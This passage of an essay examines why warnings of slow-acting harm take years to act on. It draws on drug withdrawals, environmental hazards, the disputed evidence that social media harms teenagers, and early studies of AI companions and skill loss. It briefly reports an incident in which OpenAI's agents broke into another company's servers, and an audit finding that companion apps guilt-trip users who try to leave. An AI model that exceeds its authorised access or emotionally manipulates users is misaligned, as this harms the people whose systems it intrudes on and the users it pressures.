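But company-funded trials also uncovered eight of the twenty reactions in Bennett's study, and some of these trials stopped early after independent safety committees saw the results. Committees that included company representatives are said to have delayed reporting. They acknowledged that more patients had died on the drug, but pointed out that the investigators had not attributed the deaths to it. Who controls the data therefore seems to matter at least as much as who funds the study.

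This problem applies to AI companies, which hold the most detailed records of how people use their products. In December 2025, WIRED reported claims by four anonymous people that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the report, including OpenAI's reply that it had only widened the research team's scope. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* says that Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, wrote to colleagues about a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm".

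In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders summarises a similar New York Times report from spring 2026. Anonymous sources said that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, had dropped or sidelined several internal projects, including one on how ChatGPT influences users' career decisions. Lehane said he preferred "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found. Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which published an experiment in which junior engineers who used its coding tool understood their work less well. This suggests companies have some choice about disclosing such findings, although a reputation for candour can also be good for business.

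### Studies that miss harm

Grandjean lists thirteen features of research that can distort its results. Ten tend to hide a real hazard, and three tend to suggest one that doesn't exist. Counting them doesn't show the direction of the total error, since one large bias can outweigh several small ones, but some of the ten are very common.

One reason studies can underestimate a harm is that they record people's exposure wrongly. Suppose an AI tutor lowers reading scores by ten points, and researchers compare pupils who say they use it with pupils who say they don't. If a fifth of each group has answered wrongly, the self-reported users will score on average eight points lower than they would have without the tutor, and the self-reported non-users two points lower. The researchers will measure a gap of six points instead of ten.

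Short studies can also miss harms. Nine of the twenty reactions that Bennett and colleagues examined involved drugs whose danger did not show up in licensing trials but emerged in later trials that used higher doses or lasted longer. Researchers also prefer to study hazards they already know how to measure. Grandjean counted links to scientific articles published between 2000 and 2009 and found 8,926 for lead, but only 352 in total for thirteen chemicals that American regulators had singled out as needing study.

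Studies of AI are open to all these errors, especially if they last only a few weeks or rely on people to remember how much they used a chatbot.

### "No evidence of harm"

A study that fails to find a harm may have had little chance of finding it. The companion app described earlier raised loneliness among teenagers from 20% to 20.8%. A survey of 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users would have only about a 7% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The other 93% of the time, researchers could truthfully report "no significant difference", and the company could tell parents that scientists had found no evidence of harm.

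Grandjean argues that researchers should also report how large an effect they could have missed. If the survey happened to find the true difference of 0.8 percentage points, its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, would run from about 2.7 points less loneliness to 4.3 points more. Among a million users, the upper end would mean 43,000 more lonely teenagers. That would be a good reason to pay for a bigger survey but a poor reason to ban the app, because any small enough study cannot rule out a large harm, even when the product is harmless.

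The usual statistical conventions also make early warnings easier to discount. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but a 20% risk of missing a real one of the size they are looking for. This makes sense for a scientist who wants to keep false findings out of journals, but a regulator may worry more about missing a real harm. Grandjean cites wildlife biologists who calculated that monitoring of polar bears would fail to detect 55% of precipitous declines as statistically significant. For various species of whale, the figure was between 72% and 90%.

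Chatbots are too new for anyone to have followed users for ten years, so the absence of ten-year findings is neither reassuring nor alarming. AI companies and their critics can easily make the mistake of treating it as one or the other.

### Costs that fall now

The first *Late lessons* volume judged that a lack of political will, where costs and benefits conflicted, had mattered even more than a lack of trustworthy information. It did not measure this, but the medicines data offer some support. Only 9% of the 462 medicines left the market worldwide, and 39% left it in just one country. Doctors linked metamizole, a painkiller, to a death in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. If evidence alone had decided the matter, countries would probably have agreed more often.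 Onakpoya and colleagues point out that a suspect drug may be cheaper than its alternatives, and that poorer countries have less capacity to restrict dangerous drugs. They add that a side effect may be more common in some populations than in others, which could justify different decisions.

Makers can see their own losses clearly. For the products in Bennett's study, annual sales fell from $29.1 billion before the FDA's hearings to $4.9 billion afterwards. (The paper reports a 94% fall, but its totals give 83%.) Patients who relied on a product also lose when it is no longer available, and they know they are affected.

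AI companies face the same pressure from customers, who objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. A company that withdrew a popular chatbot over a suspected slow-acting harm could expect much stronger objections.

### Retaliation against people who give warnings

Eleven of the eighteen clinicians in Bennett and colleagues' study reported personal or professional repercussions. Five said company executives had threatened them, three described lawsuits or threats of lawsuits, and one lost a university post. An investigator who had linked phenylpropanolamine, an ingredient in cold and diet remedies, to strokes told the FDA his findings orally because he believed his contract would let the manufacturer sue him if he wrote to the agency first. Similarly, after Herbert Needleman published his work on lead and children, opponents pursued him with unfounded accusations of dishonesty.

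These cases do not show how common retaliation is. Bennett's team found the clinicians through its own network of drug-safety researchers and chose products with huge sales and many injured patients, so the companies had unusually strong reasons to fight back. The pressure did not always delay action. Four of the seven products that left the market did so in the same year as the clinicians' report, although the selection favoured reports that soon led to a hearing. Retaliation may do more harm by discouraging people from reporting, and a study of published reports cannot count those who stayed silent.

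Whether AI companies retaliate against staff who give warnings is in dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. The researchers' concerns were about monitoring powerful AI systems, not slow-acting harm to users, but they also feared that the company's statements about their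 dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, staff could also be less willing to raise concerns about users' emotional reliance on AI, even if OpenAI's account of the firings is correct.

### The makers' case

Companies have a reasonable defence for some of these delays. Most products attract complaints, and a company can't withdraw a drug over every one. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a follow-up of 63 suspected drug reactions that doctors had described in five medical journals in 1997. Controlled studies later supported only three of the suspicions, but 52 of the 63 had received no further detailed evaluation, so the low count mostly reflects a lack of follow-up research.

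Blame is also easier in hindsight. A historian who knows that a drug damaged heart valves can search the archives for the first mention of heart valves, but the official who received that report saw it among reports of headaches, rashes and falls, with nothing to mark it as more important. Even a well-informed regulator could reasonably have waited. Regulators with similar concerns also sometimes chose different remedies. When troglitazone, a diabetes drug, caused deaths from liver damage, Britain withdrew it, while the United States at first required closer monitoring of patients' livers.

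Finally, honesty about a suspected harm may cost a firm a lot of money. The makers in Bennett's study paid more than $38 billion in legal settlements, including about $22 billion over fenfluramine-phentermine. A company's lawyers will therefore advise it not to describe a suspicion as a finding, and may prefer that it not investigate at all. The fines for concealment were small by comparison, so firms had little financial incentive to speak up early. But liability also gives companies a reason to make safer products, and it compensates the people they injure. Removing it would help candid firms but hurt their customers. A narrower protection for firms that promptly report a suspicion might keep most of the benefit of liability, if they remained liable for the injury itself.

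The same argument applies to AI companies. If a company discovers that heavy users of its chatbot are becoming lonelier, publishing the result could help its users but also give their lawyers evidence against the company.

### What cases chosen by outcome cannot show

All 462 medicines in the main study were eventually withdrawn. Like the European Environment Agency's fourteen hazards, they therefore can't show how often a warning is right.

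Suppose doctors raise 1,000 warnings about different drugs, of which 50 are correct. Regulators withdraw the 50 harmful drugs after an average of six years, and the other warnings are forgotten. A researcher who studies only withdrawn drugs will find 50 early warnings, all of them correct, and may conclude that regulators should act on every warning immediately. Doing so would prevent an average of six years of harm from each of the 50 drugs, but it would also remove 950 harmless ones. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how much good the 950 were doing.

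Withdrawals are also rare. Onakpoya and colleagues cite figures of under 2% for drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011, and 3% for approvals in Canada and the United States between 1992 and 2011. The remaining drugs presumably include many that attracted a warning and turned out to be safe enough. They may also include some whose harm nobody has recognised yet. Those would have the longest delays, so the median could understate the true delay for harmful drugs. Some withdrawals may have been false alarms, since many were based only on case reports.

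The same weakness is more serious in Bennett's study. Later research confirmed thirteen of the fourteen warnings that anyone followed up, but his team had chosen warnings serious enough for the FDA to consider removing the product.

Choosing cases by outcome also makes the causes of delay harder to establish. Companies funded research and feared lawsuits in many of the slow cases, but they may have done so just as often in the fast ones. To show that any of these causes lengthened the delay, a researcher would need to compare warnings where it was present with warnings where it was absent. The case studies show how each cause could delay action, and that in some cases it did, but they can't show how many years each one added.

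The follow-up of 63 case reports started with the warnings and traced them forward. This was a better design than that of the European Environment Agency's later review of suspected false alarms, which could only work backwards from alarms that people still remembered. Someone could apply the forward design to AI by keeping a dated list of every serious warning about a slow-acting harm, including those that seem foolish, and checking each one after a fixed number of years.

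## Social media and adolescents: a disputed warning

Later research confirmed most of the warnings described so far, but the warning that social media harms teenagers' mental health is still disputed two decades after Facebook opened to the public. It is the closest precedent for AI because nearly everyone in an age group uses the product and the suspected harms, such as depression and anxiety, were already common. According to *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), the average American teenager spends nearly five hours a day on social media.

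Young people's mental health worsened as social media spread. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83%. Haidt and Rausch distinguish between two questions, whether social media harms the teenagers who use it now and whether its arrival caused much of the decline that began in the early 2010s. The second question is harder to answer because an experiment today cannot show what caused a change ten years ago.

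### Correlations in large surveys

Anyone analysing a large survey must choose which answers measure well-being, what counts as technology use, and which other differences between teenagers to adjust for. Different choices give different results, so researchers can easily find what they expected. To address this, Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried a wide range of reasonable choices on three surveys covering 355,358 people in *Improving Transparency*. Teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but this use explained at most 0.4% of the variation. Orben judged such effects "probably too small to warrant policy change".

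Serious harm to a minority can still produce a figure that small. If a tenth of teenagers were heavy users, and 16.5% of them were depressed compared with 10% of other teenagers, heavy use would explain only 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed. But if heavy use caused the whole difference, it would add 6,500 cases of depression per million teenagers.

Studies that focus on heavy use and depression find larger gaps. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. In a 2022 review of 226 studies, Jeff Hancock and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a broad measure of well-being, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino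 and Rio, 2026) reports that, in a survey of over 270,000 pupils in 47 countries, girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as hours increased.

These figures do not show whether heavy social media use or poor mental health came first. The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the studies she cites do not support this, and point to a study of 6,595 American adolescents in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. They accept that some studies find effects in both directions. Even when heavy use comes first, something else, such as trouble at home, could be causing both.

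### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early history offers a way around this problem. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages before the public could join in September 2006. Students did not choose when it reached their college. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the launch dates for 775 colleges with a national student health survey that had started before Facebook existed. They compared changes in mental health at colleges that had the site with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

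Facebook's arrival raised the economists' index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. A change of that size on the IQ scale would be just over one point. The economists equate it to two more depressed students in every hundred, on top of the 25 already depressed. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and similar traits put them at higher risk of mental illness, and it seemed to grow with longer exposure. It was also larger for students living off campus, who were more likely to miss social events. This fits the economists' explanation that Facebook made it easier for students to compare their lives unfavourably with others'.

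Dean Eckles, a researcher who had worked for Facebook, raised a serious objection in statmodeling's *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Facebook reached elite universities first and many community colleges last, and students' mental health at these schools might have changed by different amounts even without Facebook. Students at the first colleges to get Facebook already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without those colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and his co-authors replied that leaving them out could hide a real effect, because their students had the longest exposure and may have been more vulnerable. The study is still one of the best available, but it concerns college students using a website that had no news feed.

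Other researchers have used the spread of fast broadband in the same way. Haidt and Rausch describe studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after fast broadband arrived, especially among young people. They found one American study with the opposite result, which its researchers attributed mainly to a stronger local economy. People use broadband for much besides social media, so these studies can't isolate the effect of social media.

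### Paying people to stop

Experiments can settle the direction of causation, at least over short periods. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid a random group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks in 2018. These users gained an hour a day, spent some of it with friends and family, and felt slightly better, but they knew less about the news. The improvement in how they felt was far smaller than the researchers would have estimated from correlations alone.

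Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a much larger version before the 2020 US election. They paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. The improvement in emotional state from leaving Instagram was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. An exploratory analysis suggested that this improvement came mainly from women under 25.

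The table sets these experiments beside two reviews of smaller trials, both of which Haidt and Rausch discuss.

| Evidence | Size | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks off Facebook, 2018 | About 1,700 people | 0.09 in well-being |
| Five extra weeks off Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 people | 0.060 in emotional state |
| Five extra weeks off Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 people | 0.041 in emotional state |
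| Review by Christopher Ferguson | 27 studies | 0.088 in mixed outcomes; not statistically significant |
| Later review of trials that restricted use | 32 trials, 5,544 people | 0.19 in depression; 0.28 in anxiety; 0.22 in well-being |

Haidt and Rausch argue that Ferguson's average mixes two opposite effects. In a reanalysis of his data, breaks from social media of less than a week made people feel worse, perhaps because of withdrawal, while longer breaks improved mental health, with an effect size of 0.156.

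The 32 trials found larger benefits than the big experiments, but they averaged only 173 participants each. Small trials are more likely to be published if their results are striking, and people who give up social media may report feeling better because they expect to. Allcott and colleagues reduced this expectation effect by having all participants leave for at least a week, so they measured only the effect of five further weeks. They also studied only adults. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment did not test the effect of less screen time.

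The size of the effect matters a great deal for policy. Haidt and Rausch apply the 0.22 figure to a standard well-being scale and estimate that two weeks of reduced use would cut clinical depression among young adults by about a third. The 0.060 figure from the 2020 Facebook experiment would imply a cut of only about a tenth. Both calculations assume everyone benefits equally.

### The case for acting

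Haidt and Rausch argue that nobody should insist on near-certainty before acting, because one possible error is much worse than the other. If social media is harmless, a minimum age of 16 makes children wait a few years for an account, whereas if it is harmful, doing nothing leaves millions of children with more mental illness. They therefore ask readers to apply the standard of proof used in civil trials, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not.

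Much of the case against social media concerns harms that a government could act on without resolving the dispute over whether scrolling, on average, causes depression. In an internal survey by Arturo Béjar, who later became a whistleblower, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) a month in 2022.

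They also point out that trials on individuals may underestimate the harm. A girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay loses touch with them, so she may feel no better even if all of them would be happier without it. In a 2023 study led by Leonardo Bursztyn, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But on average they were willing to pay to have most students on their campus, themselves included, give up the apps together.

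The companies' own research adds to the case. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of internal documents. In one six-country study, a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image problems worse, while 22% said it made them better. Another survey, of 50,590 users in ten countries, found that 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies. Users' beliefs are weaker evidence than an experiment, but these figures gave the company good reason to investigate further.

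The weakest part of the argument is its low estimate of the harm a false alarm would do. In the surveys Haidt and Rausch cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported. Haidt and Rausch set these benefits aside when asking whether the product is safe. Anyone deciding whether to restrict it has to count them, especially for teenagers who have few friends nearby.

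### The case that the effects are small or unproven

In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2024) writes that the book's claim of an epidemic caused by digital technology is "not supported by science". She warns that blaming social media could distract people from the real causes of young people's distress. If she is right, the harms of a false alarm include teenagers going without help while governments concentrate on their phones. But she also thinks the platforms need considerable reform, a view quoted in Elezea's *The great rewiring* (2024), a blog post about her review.

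International comparisons complicate the claim that social media caused the historical decline in young people's happiness. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that people under 25 are happier than they were about twenty years ago in 85 of 136 countries, but that their ratings of their own lives fell by an average of 0.86 points out of ten in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *Executive summary*, note that social media is just as common in places where young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults'. Social media might do more harm in some cultures than in others, but in that case its use alone can't explain the decline.

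Other influences may also matter more than social media. For girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school is associated with four times the gain in life satisfaction of moving from high to low social media use. These are correlations, and feeling left out at school could be partly a result of social media. Still, a government with a limited budget might reasonably start by trying to improve students' sense of belonging at school.

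In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) question how experts have summarised the evidence on social media and adolescent mental health. They examined three prominent reports, which relied on similar types of research but had less than 1% of their sources in common. The reports reached different conclusions, so a minister could find an authoritative report to support almost any policy.

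Haidt and Rausch have the stronger case on the direction of the effect on current users, since the large experiments and the college study both suggest that social media makes some people feel worse. Their critics argue more convincingly that the average effect on mood looks small and that no one can say much about the historical decline.

### Why more data did not settle it

Researchers had few good baselines for young teenagers. Some mood surveys go back decades, but most did not record which platforms each child used or how they used them. PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds, began asking about life satisfaction only in 2015, when most teenagers in rich countries already had social media. By then it was hard to find non-users who were otherwise typical, and those who avoided social media were losing time with friends who were online.

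Researchers also relied heavily on teenagers' own estimates of their use. Orben reports in *Discussion* that different measures of technology use did not agree closely, and that the most negative correlations came from asking teenagers to recall their use. Random errors in these estimates would make a harm look smaller, as in the AI tutor example. But if unhappy teenagers overestimate their time online, the surveys will exaggerate the harm.

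The platforms had much better records and could run experiments that outsiders could not. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a study called Project Mercury in which randomly chosen users left Facebook for a week. According to the company's summary, those users reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work, reportedly because staff thought media coverage of the company had "tainted" the results. The worry was reasonable, since participants knew they had quit and may have heard that quitting was good for them, but Meta could have published the findings with that caveat. The public learned of them only in November 2025, through a lawsuit.

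Meta cooperated on the 2020 election experiment and had no power to block the results, but the findings on users' emotional state did not appear until April 2025. By then, teenagers had moved to other products. The college study covers Facebook before it had a news feed, and the 2020 experiment provides little evidence about the short videos on TikTok, where the average American teenager now spends an hour and a half a day.

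### Acting without agreement on the cause

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, issued an advisory on social media. He concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to determine whether it was sufficiently safe for children, but that there were signs of a "profound risk" of harm. In effect, he treated missing proof of safety, combined with signs of danger, as enough to justify a warning. This modest standard suited an advisory, which does not require anyone to act. In 2024 he asked Congress to require warning labels.

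Australia went further in December 2025, when it raised the minimum age for accounts on ten platforms from 13 to 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that systematically fail to comply. Parliament had no fixed standard of evidence to meet. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compares the law to a minimum drinking age. Lawmakers set such limits by judging what risks children should face, without first proving how much harm each year of delay prevents.

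So far the law has changed behaviour only a little. In the first results from a long-term study by Australia's online safety regulator, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% between December and March, but the share using social media at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5% (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). Their use of AI chatbots showed no statistically significant change (Holt, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, 2026). In a separate study of 408 adolescents, 15% to 19% said they had used a fake account (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026).

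These results provide almost no evidence about whether social media causes depression. If only the 4.4% of children who stopped using it benefited, and each improved by 0.2 standard deviations, the national average would rise by less than 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 200,000 children in each of two separate surveys to detect that reliably, and the regulator surveyed just over 4,000. The law also took effect everywhere in Australia on the same day, so there is no unaffected group of Australian under-16s for comparison. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine, which may improve compliance and make any effect on mental health easier to detect.

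American courts considered harm to particular people. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that this came a day after another verdict in New Mexico, where the state had sued Meta. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, citing designs that kept users hooked, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and both companies had appealed by mid-July.

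The Los Angeles jurors applied the civil standard that Haidt and Rausch recommend, but to a narrower question. They had to decide whether the companies' conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in one woman's injuries. They did not have to decide whether social media harms the average teenager, and a different jury could reject another user's claim without contradicting them.

### What nobody measured in the early years

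Facebook had to launch in stages anyway, because its founders feared that a rush of users would overwhelm the site. They could have chosen the order of colleges at random, at least within each batch, though they might have lost ground to rivals on some campuses. A random order would have removed Eckles's main objection. The student health survey already existed, but for privacy reasons its owners would not let Braghieri and his co-authors match each college to its exact launch date, so the economists had to sort the colleges into four broad groups. Arranging in 2004 for the data to be analysed securely might have preserved those dates without identifying any college.

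Children needed a similar study a few years later, when smartphones let them use social media anywhere. Around 2010, schools could have begun asking the same questions every year about sleep, depression, time spent with friends and use of each platform. With families' consent, companies could have supplied usage records in place of teenagers' own estimates. They could also have introduced major features in some randomly chosen towns a year before others, so that whole groups of friends went without them together. If any company ran such a test, it has not published the results. Each test would have applied only to the product tested, so companies would have had to repeat it for the news feed, Instagram and short videos, each time before nearly every teenager was using them.

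## Present warnings of slow-acting harm from AI

Around 2010, few researchers were asking teenagers about particular social media platforms, partly because nobody had settled which harms to look for. Researchers who study AI now have to make the same decision. Critics have suggested that chatbots make users lonelier, less skilled, worse educated and easier to manipulate, and that they eliminate young people's first jobs. Measuring every possible harm would be expensive and produce false alarms. If researchers track twenty unrelated outcomes that AI doesn't affect, and test each at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change.

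### Choosing what to watch

Four questions can shorten the list:

1. Is there a plausible mechanism, a known way in which using the product could cause the harm?
2. Are many people exposed, or likely to be soon?
3. Would the harm be hard to reverse? If people recover within weeks of stopping, finding out late does less damage.
4. Can researchers measure the outcome, preferably before most people are exposed?

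The test does not require evidence that the harm is already happening. CFCs would have passed in 1974, when nobody had observed any loss of ozone. Passing is therefore a reason to measure something, but is not enough on its own to justify restricting it.

Some worries fail the test. One is that AI makes people less wise, because nobody agrees on how to measure wisdom. Another is that it gives everyone's emails the same bland tone. That would be widespread and easy to measure, but people could presumably go back to their old style within weeks. Emotional reliance, skill loss, weaker schooling and fewer entry-level jobs all do better, though the evidence for them varies a lot.

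### Emotional reliance

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that people become attached to companion apps much as they do to other people, because the apps are always available, seem to understand them and rarely judge them. Some apps also exploit this attachment. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, for example by making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion.

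Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, most of them through a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. Researchers can measure loneliness with questionnaires that predate chatbots. It is less clear how hard any increase in loneliness would be to reverse, since people who quickly stop using AI for company may still need years to rebuild friendships.

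*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials, run by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type or speak, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier answers.

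But the worrying result is a correlation. Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so loneliness may have led some of them to talk longer. The March 2025 version of the paper also reported small effects of voice and topic, but a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of any randomly assigned condition. The trial had no group without a chatbot. Its baseline was also poor, because nearly half the participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week and the researchers first measured dependence after a week of the study.

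In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had gone by the end.

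The word games were more habit-forming than the companion. In a survey four weeks later, 62% of the word-game group said they had carried on after the study, compared with 22% of the Replika group. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 26 were still playing and six were still chatting. This is reassuring about people paid by researchers to try a companion, but people who seek one out because they are lonely may respond differently.

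The trial was also small. With about 78 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations. Large experiments found that leaving Facebook had a benefit at most a fifth that size, and the trial could easily have missed an effect that small.

Kirk and colleagues had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. They altered the internal workings of an AI model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Each of the 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. People also found the warm versions more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over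 the month.

Over four weeks, warm chatbots had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with cold ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but a tiny average difference. The trial can't show how either compares with no chatbot. Participants told to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because the political conversations helped, not because the emotional ones did harm.

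About 23% of participants in Kirk and colleagues' study came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. The researchers estimate that warm versions of the AI caused this pattern in one extra person for every 23 users, or one in every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The evidence comes from a month of questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis, but it is a reason for researchers to follow such people for longer.

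All three trials probably tested too little use. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 adults who talk to AI socially, who averaged 5.5 hours a week, or 47 minutes a day. The trials also studied adults, but 72% of American teenagers in a survey that De Freitas cites had used an AI companion at least once, and 13% used one daily.

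Year-long studies cover heavier use but lack random assignment. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier, but only on a single survey question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use predicted no significant decline. Instead, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

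In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link was small, with one standard deviation more chatbot involvement associated, through less time with others, with about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being.

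Zhang and colleagues asked only in the second survey about time spent with other people, so they can't tell whether chatbots displaced friends or people with few friends turned to chatbots. Heavy users were also less likely to return for that survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but that can't recover what the 63% who didn't return would have reported.

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. They looked at what Replika users wrote in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum, and compared them with similar people who did not use companion apps. The Replika users' language came to suggest more loneliness, depression and suicidal thinking, but also more interest in other people. Matching users with similar non-users can't fully account for changes in people's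 lives. For example, someone whose marriage is ending might download Replika and start writing sad posts in the same month.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Gizmodo calculated that this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI now reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and the same share of them would be 1.8 million.

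Such a small percentage depends heavily on the accuracy of the software that detects attachment. If 0.1% of users were truly reliant, and the software caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, the measured rate would be 0.18%, and more than half of the people flagged would not be reliant. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false positives and that future figures may not be comparable with this one. A single count also cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment or what the users' lives were like before. OpenAI says on the same page that an update cut inadequate responses to such users by about 80%, but this measures how the chatbot behaves, not whether anyone became less reliant on it.

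Companions also help some people, at least briefly. De Freitas describes experiments where talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger. The relief continued over a week of daily use but did not increase. In a separate six-week trial, students with a wellness-oriented companion fared better than students without one. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions. On present evidence, researchers have good reason to study adolescents and heavy users closely, especially those with few friends, but nobody has good evidence that ten minutes a day harms the typical adult.

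### Skill loss

Using AI could plausibly erode workers' skills through lack of practice, and researchers can test for this by taking the tool away. Experienced workers could probably regain a lost skill with practice, but beginners who had AI from the start may never have learned it.

The best-known warning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. If introducing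 AI caused that drop, doctors would then find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand when working without it.

The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed over those six months could have caused the lower detection rate. The review mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The mix matters a great deal. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma being found. After the Polish researchers adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with 31% lower odds of detection, but they could not adjust for every difference between one season's patients and another's.

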